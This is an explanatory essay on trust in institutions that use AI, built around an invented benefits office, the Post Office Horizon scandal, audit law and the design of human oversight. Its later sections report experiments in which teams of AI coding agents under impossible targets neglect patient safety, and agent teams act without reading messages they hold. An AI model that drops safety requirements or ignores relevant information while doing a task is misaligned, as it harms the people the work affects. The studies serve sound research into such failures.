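# Trust in institutions that use AI: how to build it, keep human oversight meaningful and revise the system after harm

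## What it means to trust a system of people and machines

Public bodies and companies use artificial intelligence (AI) to help make decisions about people, such as who gets a loan, which patient a doctor sees first and whose tax return an inspector opens. The AI system is only one part of the arrangement. A company builds it, another organisation buys it, staff act on its output, managers write the rules for the staff, and a tribunal or complaints body hears from people who think the result was wrong. Someone waiting for a decision depends on all of these but will probably meet only one or two of them. System trust is the willingness to depend on such an arrangement as a whole, without judging each part. Sociologists developed the idea before modern AI, for money, medicine and air travel. The practical problem is how an institution can come to deserve such trust and keep it, including after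 its system has hurt somebody.

### A benefits office

In this invented example, an office receives 100,000 claims a year for a welfare payment. Of these, 2,000 are improper, meaning that the claimant is not entitled to the money, whether because of fraud or a mistake on the form. A vendor's model scores every claim and flags 5,000. Of the flagged claims, 1,500 are improper and the other 3,500 are false flags, meaning proper claims that the model marks as improper. Human reviewers decide whether to pay each flagged claim, and claimants can appeal against a refusal.

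The model catches 1,500 of the 2,000 improper claims, or 75%. It also leaves alone 94,500 of the 98,000 proper claims, so it sorts 96,000 of the 100,000 claims correctly, and the vendor can truthfully advertise 96% accuracy. But a program that never flagged anybody would be 98% accurate, and seven out of ten of the model's flags are wrong. Because improper claims are so rare, wrongly flagging only about 3.6% of proper claims produces 3,500 false flags, more than twice the number of improper claims the model catches. A flagged claim still has a 30% chance of being improper, against 2% for a claim picked at random, so a flag is a reason to look at the file but a poor reason to stop someone's payments. If the reviewers simply agreed with every flag, 3,500 people a year would lose payments they had a right to.

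So a lot hangs on the people around the model, and each of them leans on others.

| Party | What it does | What it relies on |
|---|---|---|
| Vendor's developers | Build and test the model | Past claims from the office, with correct outcomes on record |
| Vendor (the provider, which supplies the AI system) | Sells, documents and updates the model | Its developers' test results; the office keeping to the agreed use |
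| Managers of the office (the deployer, which uses the system in its own work) | Buy the model, write the manual, set staffing and targets | The vendor's error figures; reviewers catching false flags |
| Operators | Run the model day to day | Complete claim data; notice from the vendor when the model changes |
| Reviewers | Decide each flag | The evidence in the file; time and authority from managers |
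| Front-desk staff | Take claims and explain decisions | Reasons from reviewers that they can pass on |
| Appeal body | Decides contested refusals afresh | A full record from the office; claimants knowing that they can appeal |
| Outside auditor | Checks the office and the vendor on the public's behalf | Access to records; honest documentation |
| Claimants | Supply information and live with the result | Everyone above |

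The reviewers' job is an example of human oversight, the task of monitoring an AI system and correcting, overriding or stopping it. But the managers and reviewers can each leave the checking to the other. The managers count on the reviewers to catch false flags, while a reviewer may rely on the model, assuming that no sensible manager would buy one that is wrong seven times in ten.

### Relying without trusting

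Reliance is acting on what another person or system provides, with or without trust. The philosopher Annette Baier, in *Trust and Antitrust* (1986), distinguished the two with the example of a local shop where someone has poisoned the food. People may have to keep buying there, relying on the new security guards and the shopkeeper's wish for profit, even though they no longer trust the shop. For Baier, trust is reliance on another's good will, so it can be betrayed. Kant's neighbours only relied on his regular habits to set their clocks, so they would have been disappointed, but not let down, if he had slept in one day.

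A claimant who distrusts the benefits office will still file a claim because the rent is due. A rising number of claims is therefore not evidence of trust, and neither is a low number of appeals. Townley and Garfield point out in *Public Trust* (2013) that a person may also trust a colleague without finding her reliable, and they apply the same distinction to institutions.

According to the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Trust*, most philosophers treat trust as reliance plus something more, but they disagree about what that is. Baier says it is good will. The political theorist Russell Hardin says it is self-interest, because the trusted party wants the relationship to continue and so takes the other's interests into account. Others say it is a moral commitment. Hardin's account fits the benefits office badly, since the claimant has nowhere else to go and the office loses nothing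 by annoying her. Its reason to treat her well has to come from something else, such as professional duty, law or an appeal body that overturns bad decisions.

Trust is an attitude toward another party, while trustworthiness is the set of qualities that make that party deserve trust, whether or not anyone trusts it. A warrant links the two. It is the evidence or enforceable commitment that gives one party good reason to rely on another. The vendor's test results are a warrant for the managers, as is a contract clause that makes the vendor pay for undisclosed errors. Trust can be misplaced even when the warrant is good, because honest tests on last year's claims may not hold for this year's. More trust is also not always better, since conspiracy and exploitation, as Baier noted, thrive on it too.

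### From a person to a whole system

Trusting a person usually means trusting them with something in particular and leaving them some discretion over it. Baier's example of overstepping is a babysitter who decides that the nursery would look better purple and starts painting it. Similarly, a claimant who trusts a reviewer to decide about one payment has not agreed to a general inspection of her life.

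Engineers speak of trust in automation even though a tool has no good will to rely on. In *Trust in automation* (2004), Lee and See defined this trust as an attitude about whether the automation will help a person reach a goal when the situation is uncertain and the person is vulnerable. They emphasize calibration, the match between that attitude and what the machine can do. The crew of the cruise ship Royal Majesty trusted a malfunctioning navigation system too much, and the ship drifted off course for 24 hours before it ran aground. Some paper mill operators had too little trust in automatic controllers and rejected ones that might have helped them. People can also calibrate their trust to specific tasks. For example, a reviewer in the benefits office might learn that the model does well on housing costs but badly on irregular wages.

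In *Rethinking Trust in Responsible AI* (2025), Tropmann-Frick, Gille and colleagues argue that "trust" is a misleading word for AI systems and that people should speak of relying on them instead. A model that fails has malfunctioned rather than broken a promise. Trust belongs to the designers, developers and deployers, whom others can hold accountable for what they did. The dispute with the engineers is partly about wording, since a reviewer can treat a flag as exactly a 30% chance and separately ask whether the vendor has been honest about that figure.

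Trust in a team concerns whether colleagues do their share and speak up, which cannot be determined by measuring one person's attitude to an AI system. Researchers confuse the two fairly often. *Same Team Label, Different Evidence* (Shi, Wang and colleagues, 2026) reviews 86 papers on people working with AI. Of the 27 that dealt with a single person and an AI system, 14 used the vocabulary of teams and collaboration. "Trust" in this literature may mean one person's reliance on the AI, confidence among human teammates or confidence in the institution that deploys it. An experiment in which lone volunteers accept a model's advice is weak evidence about whether claimants trust a benefits office.

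An organisation outlasts its staff, so trust in it has to rest on its rules and habits as well as on individuals. Purves, Sturm and Madock, in *What to Trust When We Trust Artificial Intelligence* (2024), offer a test for decisions about who qualifies for some benefit or burden, such as those the benefits office makes. They treat the AI as a distributed system inside an institution. That system is trustworthy if it is competent at the task, responds to the morally relevant facts of the setting, and there is public evidence of both. This test requires more than reliability, but it does not assume that software has a conscience.

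The whole system includes the links between organisations and the rules that give a machine's output authority. Yasseri, Cui and Mutzner, in *Behavioural Sociology of Humans and Machines* (2026), observe that machine outputs can acquire authority through delegation and organisational rules. For example, a risk score gains authority when a manual requires reviewers to justify in writing any decision to ignore it.

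### Luhmann, Giddens and the front desk

The German sociologist Niklas Luhmann argued that people trust without checking because they have no choice but to simplify. The future could go too many ways, and trust lets a person act as if much of that uncertainty were gone. Nobody can know every employee of a bank or a hospital, so people in modern societies shift much of their trust from individuals to systems. In Luhmann's account, a patient relies on medical training, second opinions and tested treatments more than on a particular doctor's character (Keymolen, 2016).

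Luhmann's *Familiarity, Confidence, Trust* (2000), first published in 1988, distinguishes confidence from trust. People have confidence when they do not consider alternatives, as when they leave the house each morning without a weapon. Trust involves a choice they could have declined, such as hiring a babysitter or buying a used car. People blame something outside themselves when confidence fails, but they also regret their own decision when trust fails. System trust is close to confidence. Claimants never chose the model, so they will blame the office if it fails them. The managers have their own decision to regret, because they chose the model from a vendor they could have turned down. Luhmann also thought that confidence can turn into trust once people see a way to avoid the relationship, as claimants would if they could ask for a decision made without the model.

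The British sociologist Anthony Giddens, in *The Consequences of Modernity* (1990), agreed with much of this but paid more attention to "access points", the places where laypeople meet the system. Laypeople cannot inspect the expertise behind a doctor, bank clerk or flight attendant, and Giddens called trust in that expertise a "faceless commitment". At access points they also encounter "facework", the conduct by which a representative shows competence and integrity. Giddens thought the studied calm of a cabin crew probably reassures passengers as much as any announcement of safety statistics. Keymolen, who is afraid of flying, describes knowing the statistics and the airline's record but still watching the flight attendants to see whether they looked nervous.

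For the benefits office, the access points are the front desk, the phone line and the refusal letter. A rude or confused clerk can damage trust there regardless of the model's error rate, and experiments could test how far that distrust spreads to the rest of the system. Giddens expected bad encounters to make people cynical, or to make them withdraw if they could, but most claimants can't. Facework is also poor evidence of how well the system works. A cabin crew may be calm without having inspected the engines, and a kind clerk may not know that 70% of flags are wrong.

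### Who checks on the public's behalf

In *The Sanction of Authority* (2021), Knowles and Richards build on these ideas to argue that the usual models of trust in AI do not fit the public. Those models assume a user who judges whether a system is able and well-intentioned, decides to accept the risk, and then acts. Members of the public lack the expertise to judge one system, let alone the growing number that affect them, and often do not know that they have encountered one. They cannot weigh risks they do not understand, and they cannot refuse, because "the general public are not users of AI; they are subject to AI." Public distrust therefore will not discipline the companies through the market, as a boycott might.

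This argument leaves trust in the institution around AI, by which Knowles and Richards mean the rules and the bodies that enforce them, not the firms that make or use the systems. People need to see that rules exist, that someone has the power to enforce them, and that offenders are punished. Expert auditors would read the technical documentation and give or withhold approval, the "sanction of authority" of the title. Publicly admitting that a harmful system has been withdrawn should build trust, because it shows that the checks are working. Explaining to the public how a model works inside may damage trust, by implying that ordinary people have to do the checking themselves. That last claim needs careful handling in a benefits office. A refused claimant does not need to know how the model works, but she does need the reasons for her refusal in order to appeal, and Knowles and Richards do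 want the public to be able to challenge AI systems.

Survey data partly support Knowles and Richards's conceptual argument. *Uneven Use, Similar Trust Generative AI in Denmark and Romania* (2026) draws on a cross-national survey by Gillespie and colleagues, in which the strongest drivers of trust in AI were confidence in the entities developing it and a belief that regulation is adequate. Danes trust their public institutions highly, yet they rated their trust in AI at 3.8 on a seven-point scale, compared with 4.1 in Romania. Romanians also rated the safeguards around AI higher (4.2 against 3.7). Two countries are weak evidence, but the pattern fits the view that people look for protection against AI in particular rather than relying on their general trust in institutions. *Conditional Values* (2026) is harder to reconcile with the argument. It describes people who welcome AI because they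 think existing institutions are corrupt or biased and imagine the machine as a cleaner alternative. For example, a claimant who distrusts an office because she suspects its clerks of prejudice may prefer the model for that reason.

A more basic objection is that trust in an institution can hide its faults. Giddens, who supplied much of the material for this objection, wrote that experts keep a "backstage", partly because they need to concentrate and partly because patients would trust medical staff less if they knew about all the mistakes on the wards. He also thought that daily life largely forces people to trust systems of experts by closing off the alternatives. Suppose the benefits office's vendor earns a fee for every refused claim and also pays the auditor who certifies the model. The certificate reassures claimants, and that reassurance protects the people who profit from wrong refusals.

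Knowles and Richards recognize some of this, counting self-certification by companies and the concealment of bad systems among the things that erode trust. But an auditor is one more institution to trust. Frederiksen, in *Trust* (2017), recalls David Hume's advice to design political institutions as if everyone in them were dishonest, and notes that people must then trust the checks and balances. Auditing can still be useful, but a certificate is worth little until one knows who pays the auditor and whether the auditor has ever refused to certify a paying client. Baier proposed that proper trust should survive both sides being aware of it. That condition is useful here because it can be applied by asking whether the claimants would still trust the system after reading the vendor's contract.

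### Three questions to ask after harm

When something goes wrong, we can ask whether the outcome was bad, whether anyone acted badly, and whether the system was badly designed. People tend to combine these three questions into one by asking whose fault it was.

In an invented example, Ana is a claimant whose employer pays her every four weeks. Once a year, she receives two wages in the same calendar month. The model treats this as a jump in income and flags her claim. As the manual requires, the reviewer checks the flag against the wage record, which is the same record the model used. It shows two payments, so the reviewer refuses the claim, and Ana goes eight weeks without money until she wins her appeal. The outcome was bad because the rules entitled her to the payment. Nobody acted badly, because the reviewer followed the manual and neither the managers nor the vendor had yet seen any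 sign of the problem. The design was bad because the second check used the same data as the first, so it could not catch this error for Ana or anyone else paid every four weeks.

In one variation of this case, the manual requires the reviewer to ask for payslips before refusing and allows time for it, but the reviewer ticks the box without asking. Ana suffers exactly the same harm, but this time the reviewer acted badly and the procedure was reasonable. In a second variation, the reviewer does ask, but the employer's payroll clerk sends a payslip with an honest typing error. Ana loses her money again, though the reviewer behaved well and the design was sound, because no affordable procedure catches every wrong document. In a third, it is late on a Friday and the reviewer approves the whole pile unread. Ana gets paid, which is the right result, but the reviewer's conduct was terrible. The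 design is terrible too, because nobody would notice the unread approvals and no one will complain about them.

The evidence differs as well. Whether the outcome was bad depends on the true facts and the entitlement rules. Conduct has to be judged by what a person knew, and had the time and authority to do, on the day. This is harder when many people each contributed a little, which theorists call the problem of many hands. Judging the design requires looking at many cases, because one wrongful refusal reveals little about it. Testing the model alone is not enough either. Knowles and Richards point out that a working component does not guarantee a trustworthy system, and that a system with an untrustworthy AI component can still be trustworthy if the people around it make up for the fault. An office that checks only for misconduct and closes the file when it finds none may still owe Ana for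 her eight weeks, and the next person with two paydays in a month will get the same letter.

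## Building trust between teams and organisations

The managers of the benefits office cannot read their vendor's code every morning, and the vendor cannot sit beside the reviewers to see how they use the scores. Each has to take a good deal of the other's work as given. What the managers can do is write down everything they take as given and see how much of it has any evidence behind it. One person, probably whoever is responsible for the system, can do this in five steps:

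1. Map who relies on whom, one link at a time, including links that no contract covers. Reviewers rely on managers to have bought a decent model, for example.
2. Write down what each link assumes, in a form that could turn out to be false. "The vendor is competent" is no use. "The model flags at most 4% of proper claims" is better, because somebody can count.
3. Attach a warrant to each assumption, or write "none".
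4. Name the person who must pass on bad news about it, and the person who must receive it.
5. Say what would end the reliance, and what the office would do instead.

For the benefits office, part of the result might look like this:

| Who relies on whom | Assumption | Warrant | Bad news goes from, to | What ends the reliance |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Managers on vendor | The model flags at most 4% of proper claims | Vendor's tests; a monthly sample that the office checks itself | Vendor's head of testing, to the system manager | Two months above 4%: staff stop using the flags |
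| Operators on vendor | The model changes only after notice | Contract clause; version number in the logs | Vendor's release manager, to the head operator | Any unannounced change: back to the old version |
| Managers on reviewers | Reviewers catch false flags | None | Any reviewer, to the head of claims | Nobody can say until somebody measures it |
| Appeal body on office | The file holds everything the reviewer saw | Access to logs | Records officer, to the appeal body's clerk | One missing document: the appeal body asks for full logs in every case |

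The most useful entry is the assumption with no warrant. The managers and reviewers had each left the checking to the other, and a gap like that is easy to miss until someone has to fill in the box.

To be able to end its reliance on the model, the office needs to set the threshold in advance, because when a bad month arrives, people will argue that it was unusual. The office also needs a fallback. If everyone who knew how to pick claims for review without the model has left, the office will keep using it whatever the map shows, much as Baier's customers keep using the poisoned shop.

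The five steps rest more on cases and common sense than on trials, because research offers limited help. Rebecca Vining and colleagues reviewed 54 papers, chosen from 803, on trustworthy AI and trust within organisations. According to a summary by their research centre, ADAPT (2025), few studies follow an organisation over time, and researchers pay little attention to the setting or to how ready the organisation was. Vining and her colleagues argue that complying with a list of ethical principles does not by itself produce trust. *Understanding AI Trustworthiness*, a review of papers from two AI ethics conferences, also found more progress on technical attributes than in other areas.

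### What each warrant proves

A contract and a test result are evidence of quite different things, though people often talk about "assurance" as if more of it were simply better.

| Warrant | What it proves | What it leaves open | Who usually pays |
|---|---|---|---|
| Test results | How the model did on certain data on a certain date | Whether next year's claims look the same | Vendor |
| Safety case | That someone has argued from evidence to a claim of safety, in a form that others can attack | Whether the argument is right | Whoever writes it, vendor or deployer |
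| Contract terms | What the vendor owes if a promise fails | Whether the promise will hold | Both, through the price and the lawyers |
| Access to logs | What the system and the staff did in each case | Whether they were right to do it | Deployer, in storage and analysts' time |
| Independent audit | That an outsider compared practice with a stated standard | Anything outside the standard or the sample | Usually the organisation under audit |
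| Certification | That a product or firm met a fixed standard when the certifier looked | Later versions and other uses | The firm that wants the certificate |

A contract changes who loses money from errors, though it gives no direct evidence about the model. A vendor's refusal to accept any penalty for undisclosed errors gives managers a reason for caution. Logs are the only item here that the office can consult without the vendor's help when something goes wrong, provided that the contract gives it a complete, readable copy. Getting that copy is much harder once a dispute has begun.

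A safety case is a written argument, with evidence, that a system is acceptably safe for a particular use and setting. Engineers in industries such as nuclear power and offshore oil have long produced them. The author starts with a main claim, breaks it into smaller claims that together would make it true, and attaches evidence to each.

Suppose the benefits office adds a second reviewer and refuses a flagged application only if both reviewers agree with the model. Its main claim might be that the model and reviewers together wrongly refuse no more than 50 people a year. Three smaller claims support it. The model wrongly flags at most 3,500 people a year, according to last year's figures. Each reviewer catches 90% of these errors, according to a trial with known answers. The reviewers make their mistakes independently, so both miss only 1% of the errors, or at most 35 people.

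A test report would have contained the first two numbers but probably not the third claim, because nobody tested it. The argument depends on that claim, so the author has to write it down, and a reader who knows nothing about machine learning can then ask whether it is true. It was false in Ana's case, because a second reviewer following the same manual would have checked the same wage record.

Safety cases have a weakness because the people who write them generally want the system approved, and someone who starts with the conclusion can usually find evidence for it. The office should therefore pay someone else to look for flaws in the argument, publish the objections that remain unanswered, and reopen the safety case whenever the model, the manual or the mix of claimants changes.

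### When two checks fail together

The office's claim about independence can be put into numbers. If each reviewer misses 10% of false flags and their mistakes are independent, both miss 1% of them (0.10 × 0.10 = 0.01).

Now suppose that 30% of each reviewer's misses have a shared cause, such as a wage record that would mislead anyone who read it. Both reviewers then miss the same 3% of all false flags (30% of 10%). Each also misses another 7% for reasons of their own, and those misses coincide in roughly 0.5% of false flags. In total, both reviewers miss about 3.5% of false flags (0.03 + 0.07² = 0.0349). The office wrongly refuses 122 people a year instead of 35, so its safety case fails even though each reviewer is as accurate as the trial showed.

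Adding a third reviewer who reads the same wage record barely helps. The total miss rate becomes 0.03 + 0.07³, or just over 3%, which is still 106 people. Asking for payslips in some cases might reduce the shared portion of the misses from 30% to 15%. Two reviewers would then miss 0.015 + 0.085², or about 2.2%, which is 78 people. That is fewer than with a third reviewer, and requesting payslips may well cost less than another salary.

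Managers rarely know how much their checks have in common, but they can estimate it by planting test cases with known answers. In 1,000 planted false flags, two independent reviewers should both miss about 10, so 35 double misses would strongly suggest that the reviewers' errors are linked. Someone then has to look for the cause, which might be the data, the training course, the Friday deadline or the second reviewer being able to see the first one's decision.

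Two AI reviewers built on the same model and reading the same file may well miss the same errors. *Groups of AI agents underuse resources despite shared evidence of increased capacity* (2026) offers some loosely related evidence. In one experiment, groups of nine agents had eight jobs to complete. With a model called Sol, groups in which each agent received a different number completed 7.25 jobs on average, compared with 5.12 when all nine received the same number. Across all the groups, the agents requested one of the options almost equally often in both conditions (158 and 160 times out of 216), so the difference apparently came from how the choices clustered within each group. The experiment tested how agents share out work, so it doesn't measure how often two AI reviewers would miss the same error.

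### Audits, and who can perform them

An outside auditor should be less likely to share insiders' blind spots, unless the auditor only reruns the vendor's tests on the vendor's data. The auditor also has to be free to report unwelcome findings.

In July 2026 Illinois became the first American state to require independent audits of AI developers. The Illinois General Assembly's *Artificial Intelligence Safety Measures Act* covers large frontier developers, companies with annual revenue above $500 million that train models using more than 10²⁶ computing operations. From 1 January 2028 they must hire an outside auditor every year to check whether they have complied with the Act's rules on their safety frameworks, which are published plans for managing catastrophic risks. The bill passed the House 110 to 0 and the Senate 52 to 5, with support from AI companies, according to Governing's *Illinois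 Moves to Become the First State to Mandate AI Safety Audits* (2026).

To protect the auditor's independence, the Act bars the auditor and the company from having a financial interest in each other and bars fees that depend on the result. The auditor can see unredacted documents, but the company may require the auditor to read them on its premises and may restrict note-taking. The lead auditor must sign a report that describes any material departures from the rules, assesses the company's internal controls and discloses the auditor's conflicts of interest.

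But the company still chooses and pays the auditor, so an auditor who wants to be rehired has a reason to be lenient. The company also redacts the report, within limits set by the Act, before publishing it and sending it to the state. The law firm DLA Piper, in *The Artificial Intelligence Safety Measures Act* (2026), notes that no state body has an explicit right to the unredacted version. More fundamentally, the company writes the framework. The Act lists the topics a framework must cover, including how the company defines its risk thresholds, but lets the company set those thresholds, so a developer could pass by keeping to lax ones.

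The law firm Cooley, in *Illinois SB 315 signals next phase of AI regulation* (2026), sees the Act as a move from disclosure toward outside verification. But the technology trade association NetChoice (2026) told legislators that such audits would be theatre because they lack recognised standards, certified auditors and established methods. It also complained that nobody had defined "meaningful" human oversight. The final Act still uses the phrase "no meaningful human oversight" in its definition of catastrophic risk, but does not define the phrase.

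Malackowski and Malackowski (2026), in *Illinois Ordered an Audit of AI Developers. Who Will Do It?*, agree that the profession of auditing AI developers does not exist yet. Accounting firms know how to check a company against a written set of controls but would have to acquire expertise in frontier models. Specialised AI evaluation groups have that expertise, but many have research relationships with the companies they would audit. Unlike NetChoice, Malackowski and Malackowski see this as a reason to start building the profession, as the United States did for financial auditing after the securities laws of 1933 and 1934. They run an AI assurance company, so they would profit if they are right, and NetChoice represents an industry that would bear the cost.

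Both sides have a point, because the audit involves two kinds of question. An accountant with some technical help can establish whether a company ran the tests it promised, on the dates it promised, and whether the executive in charge of safety had the power to delay a release. But an auditor cannot determine by following auditing standards whether those tests would detect a dangerous model, because that is a scientific question. Readers of the first reports should check which questions the auditor answered. Lawmakers elsewhere are still working out who should qualify as an auditor. DLA Piper describes a federal discussion draft under which the government would license the auditing bodies, and a Virginia law that orders a study of the idea.

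The benefits office's vendor is far too small to be covered by the Illinois Act, so the office has to write its own audit terms. It could let the vendor pay for the audit but choose the auditor itself, and appoint them for a non-renewable three-year term. It could also require the auditor to send the full report to the office, the appeal body and the vendor on the same day.

### The Post Office and Horizon

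Horizon was accounting software with no AI in it, and it led to what may be the worst miscarriage of justice in British history. The state-owned Post Office began installing it in branches around September 1999. Self-employed subpostmasters run most branches, and the Post Office held them responsible for missing cash. Horizon sometimes showed shortfalls that did not exist.

People in both organisations knew that this could happen. The Post Office Horizon IT Inquiry (2025) found that some employees of Fujitsu, the supplier, had discovered before the roll-out that the system could produce false data. A new version released in 2010 had the same kind of fault, and the inquiry concluded that a number of employees at Fujitsu and the Post Office knew about it. Sir Wyn Williams, the retired judge chairing the inquiry, found that they "maintained a fiction" that the data were accurate, as City AM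 reported in *Post Office and Fujitsu chiefs ‘maintained fiction’ on faulty Horizon system*.

The Post Office treated branch figures from Fujitsu's Horizon system as evidence of theft and brought many of the prosecutions itself. BTW Media's *Fujitsu Horizon and the supplier record behind a public accounting scandal* explains that Fujitsu did not decide whom to prosecute, but it controlled much of the technical evidence on which those decisions depended. The courts took the figures from the Post Office, and each conviction could then look like further confirmation that Horizon worked.

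The courts had a legal reason not to ask for more. Under a 1984 statute for England and Wales, prosecutors who relied on a computer record had to show that the computer had been working properly. Parliament repealed that rule in 1999 on the Law Commission's advice, and courts returned to the common-law presumption that a computer was working correctly unless there was evidence to the contrary. The Post Office had argued for the change, according to Solicitors Journal's *Reimagining access to justice in a digital age*. Its Horizon prosecutions began in 2000, when the change took effect. A subpostmaster could in theory rebut the presumption, but Fujitsu and the Post Office held the evidence of faults.

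Between 1999 and 2015, courts reportedly convicted more than 900 subpostmasters of theft, fraud and false accounting on the basis of Horizon data. The law firm Mayer Brown (2025) compares this with 90 convictions in the preceding 11 years, a rise from about eight a year to more than fifty. Prosecutors took roughly 1,000 people to court, and only 50 to 60 were not convicted. The Independent reported in *Post Office Horizon scandal may have caused at least 13 suicides* that the inquiry found a "real possibility" that 13 people had killed themselves as a result of what happened to them.

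The sevenfold rise in Post Office convictions should have made someone suspicious. But an organisation that believes in its new accounting system can also take such a rise as proof that the system is catching thefts that used to go undetected. This is a good reason to write down in advance which results would make the organisation stop relying on the system. If the Post Office had agreed in 1999 to suspend prosecutions and call in outside engineers once convictions doubled, its managers would have had to break that agreement to keep prosecuting.

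According to Computer Weekly, a 2018 High Court case established that Horizon errors had caused phantom losses. Parliament quashed the convictions by statute on 24 May 2024. Fujitsu (2025) has apologised for its role and is discussing a contribution to compensation with the government, which had reported payments of about £1.6 billion by June 2026. By July 2026 the inquiry had published one volume, on the human impact and compensation, with five still to come, so its full findings about who was to blame are not yet available.

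The presumption outlasted the convictions. It was still the law when the UK government's *Use of evidence generated by software in criminal proceedings* (2025) asked for views in January 2025, and when that consultation closed in April. According to EWI's *Call for evidence Use of evidence generated by software in criminal proceedings*, the ministry wanted any reform to cover only evidence that software generates, including AI, and to exclude material that a device merely records. In its press release, the UK government blamed the miscarriages on deliberate failures to examine and disclose evidence. That is partly fair, since a prosecutor who hides known faults can defeat almost any rule. But the presumption also meant that nobody had to produce evidence of reliability in the first place, and it left the party with the least access to the system to find the faults.

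A map of reliance would list the presumption as the warrant, although it really allows people to rely on a system without one. An appeal body that hears AI cases can decline to apply the presumption. When Ana disputes what the wage record means, the office should have to disclose the known faults in the model and the wage data without waiting for her to guess them.

### Getting bad news to someone who will act

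Some people at the Post Office and Fujitsu knew about the faults for years, but the prosecutions continued. In some cases like this, people keep quiet to conceal a problem deliberately, but fear is probably a more common reason.

The management researcher Amy Edmondson expected hospital units with better leadership to make fewer drug errors, but across eight units she found that the better-rated ones had higher rates of detected errors. Psych Safety's *Learning from Mistakes Is Easier Said Than Done* summarises her explanation that the detected error rate depends both on how many errors people make and on how willing they are to report them. In the punitive units, the nurse managers tended to wear business suits, and one nurse recalled being made to feel like a naughty two-year-old. In the more open units, they often wore scrubs and talked about their own mistakes, according to Harvard Magazine's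 *Secret Errors Kill* (2001). These differences appeared between wards of the same hospital, so a policy from head office may not be enough to make staff willing to report errors.

Edmondson (1999), in *Psychological Safety and Learning Behavior in Work Teams*, surveyed 427 members of 51 teams at an office furniture company. Psychological safety is a shared belief that the team will not embarrass or punish someone for speaking up. It correlated at 0.80 with learning behaviour, such as discussing errors and asking for help, though that figure is somewhat inflated because the same people rated both. It correlated at 0.60 with ratings of the team's learning by managers outside the team, and at 0.47 with their ratings of its performance. Those correlations are still substantial, but a survey at one company cannot show whether safety improves performance or success makes people feel safe.

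For the benefits office, this means that a vendor who reports twelve faults a year may be a better partner than one who reports none. A contract that fines the vendor for every fault gives it a financial reason to hide faults. A better contract would impose no fine for faults the vendor reports promptly and a large fine for those it conceals. These terms would be separate from any duty to tell a regulator.

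Even people who are not afraid may assume that a problem is somebody else's, which psychologists call diffusion of responsibility. This is difficult to study in real organisations, such as hospitals, because researchers cannot repeat the same situation many times with one rule changed. They can do so with teams of AI agents, which are language models that use tools to carry out tasks.

Srinivasan, Matthews and colleagues (2026), in *Aligning AI Teams*, compared a single agent with a team of one project manager and eight coders, all running on the same model. In one task, the agents built a program to decide which intensive-care patients to treat for sepsis, a deadly reaction to infection. The program had to catch 95% of cases and keep the average cost below $1,000 a patient, but the researchers had made it impossible to do both. In another, the agents built a news recommender with incompatible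 targets for avoiding misinformation and attracting views. The team usually did worse on safety. With Anthropic's Mythos Preview, the most capable of the five models tested, the team's sepsis detection rate was 59 percentage points lower than the single agent's, but the gap on the recommender was only 3 points. An institution therefore cannot infer how a team will behave from tests of one agent, or even from tests of the same team on another task.

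The researchers then changed how the team worked. Averaged over the five models, the safety scores differed from those of the unmodified team as follows, in percentage points:

| Arrangement | Sepsis | Recommender |
|---|---|---|
| Single agent instead of a team | +24.1 | +12.4 |
| Group chat | +12.5 | +4.3 |
| Written safety specification | +15.2 | +5.3 |
| One coder named as safety lead | +26.4 | +1.5 |
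| Safety lead and written specification | +31.8 | +8.5 |

Naming a lead worked very well on sepsis and did almost nothing on the recommender. The combination was the most reliable. Neither having agents review each other's work nor telling every coder that they were personally responsible for the whole system's safety helped reliably. Unlike the other coders, the lead had explicit authority to change any file, whoever had written it.

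Srinivasan and colleagues also had another model read the transcripts to see whether any agent had tested the finished program, noticed harm and tried to fix it. On sepsis, these three behaviours accounted statistically for 84% of the gap between the team and the single agent, which fits diffusion of responsibility well. On the recommender they accounted for only 16%, so something else explained most of the gap. All the models came from one company, and AI coders have no careers to protect, so the results may not apply to other models or to human staff. Still, an office that has told all its staff that "safety is everyone's job" might try giving one named manager the power to switch off the flags and a page defining what counts as harm.

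Organisations face a further difficulty because their members answer to different people. In *Worse Together*, Paliskara, Namchittai and Lampinen (2026) studied a similar problem in 77 scenarios involving AI agents and a shared resource, such as a clinic's calendar or a computing budget. Giving each user a separate agent generally produced worse results for the group than having one agent serve everyone. When sharing a computing budget, teams of Claude Opus 5 agents that could message each other achieved 30% of the best possible value, compared with 64% for a single coordinator.

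In the clinic, urgent patients sometimes gave their information over several calls. In 80% of the cases where the Opus 5 team failed to book such a patient in time, at least one agent had all the relevant facts by the end. In another setting, agents placed a joint food order or booking for a group in which one user had a special request. The request was sent to the agent that placed the order at least 94% of the time, but that agent had read it before ordering only 47% to 67% of the time.

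Putting a lead in charge of the final order did not fix this. When Paliskara and colleagues reran Opus 5 teams that had failed, 47% succeeded with a lead, against 46% with no change. Blocking the order until the agent had read its pending messages raised the success rate to 73%. The benefits office could similarly block the installation of a new version of the model until the head operator has opened every fault notice from the vendor and recorded what the office will do about it.

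## Giving human overseers the power to change an outcome

A head operator who reads every fault notice before installing a new version of the model cannot protect anyone without the power to refuse the installation. Reviewers can similarly lack the power to change a decision. Institutions that use AI often reassure people that there is "a human in the loop", but the phrase means only that a person sits somewhere between the model and the final decision.

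Suppose two benefits offices use the same model, and each gets 3,500 false flags a year. In one, the reviewers clear 80% of the false flags, so 700 people wrongly lose their payments. In the other, they clear 10%, so 3,150 people do. Both offices can truthfully tell a minister that a trained member of staff decides every flagged claim. But the second office has only nominal oversight, meaning that people review the decisions but rarely change a wrong outcome.

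Counting how often reviewers disagree with the model does not reliably distinguish a good office from a bad one. The table assumes that reviewers in both offices also mistakenly clear 10% of the 1,500 improper claims. It adds a third office where reviewers clear 59% of flags at random.

| Reviewers | False flags cleared | Improper claims cleared | Share of flags overruled | People wrongly refused |
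|---|---|---|---|---|
| Careful | 2,800 | 150 | 59% | 700 |
| Rubber-stamping | 350 | 150 | 10% | 3,150 |
| Random | 2,065 | 885 | 59% | 1,435 |

The random reviewers overrule the model as often as the careful ones, but they wrongly refuse twice as many people and pay out on 885 improper claims. So before launch, managers need to know what share of false flags the reviewers clear and what share of correct flags they uphold.

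### Where to put the person

Gaube, Langer and colleagues (2026), in *Keeping an Eye on AI*, define human oversight as a deliberate activity, so just being near the system does not count. Someone has to give named people the job, train them and fit the job into the organisation. Gaube and colleagues judge oversight by how much it reduces the likelihood and severity of harm. A designer can put the overseer in several places, each of which gives the overseer a different kind of power.

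| Position | In the benefits office | What it can do for Ana | What it tends to miss |
|---|---|---|---|
| Approving each decision | A reviewer decides every flagged claim | Pay her before she loses anything | Patterns across thousands of claims |
| Watching and intervening | The model stops payments itself, and an operator can reverse it | Rescue her, if the operator notices in time | Errors that look normal on the screen |
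| Reviewing samples or totals | An analyst checks 250 flags a year and the monthly error rates | Usually nothing now, but perhaps a better model next year | Rare problems |
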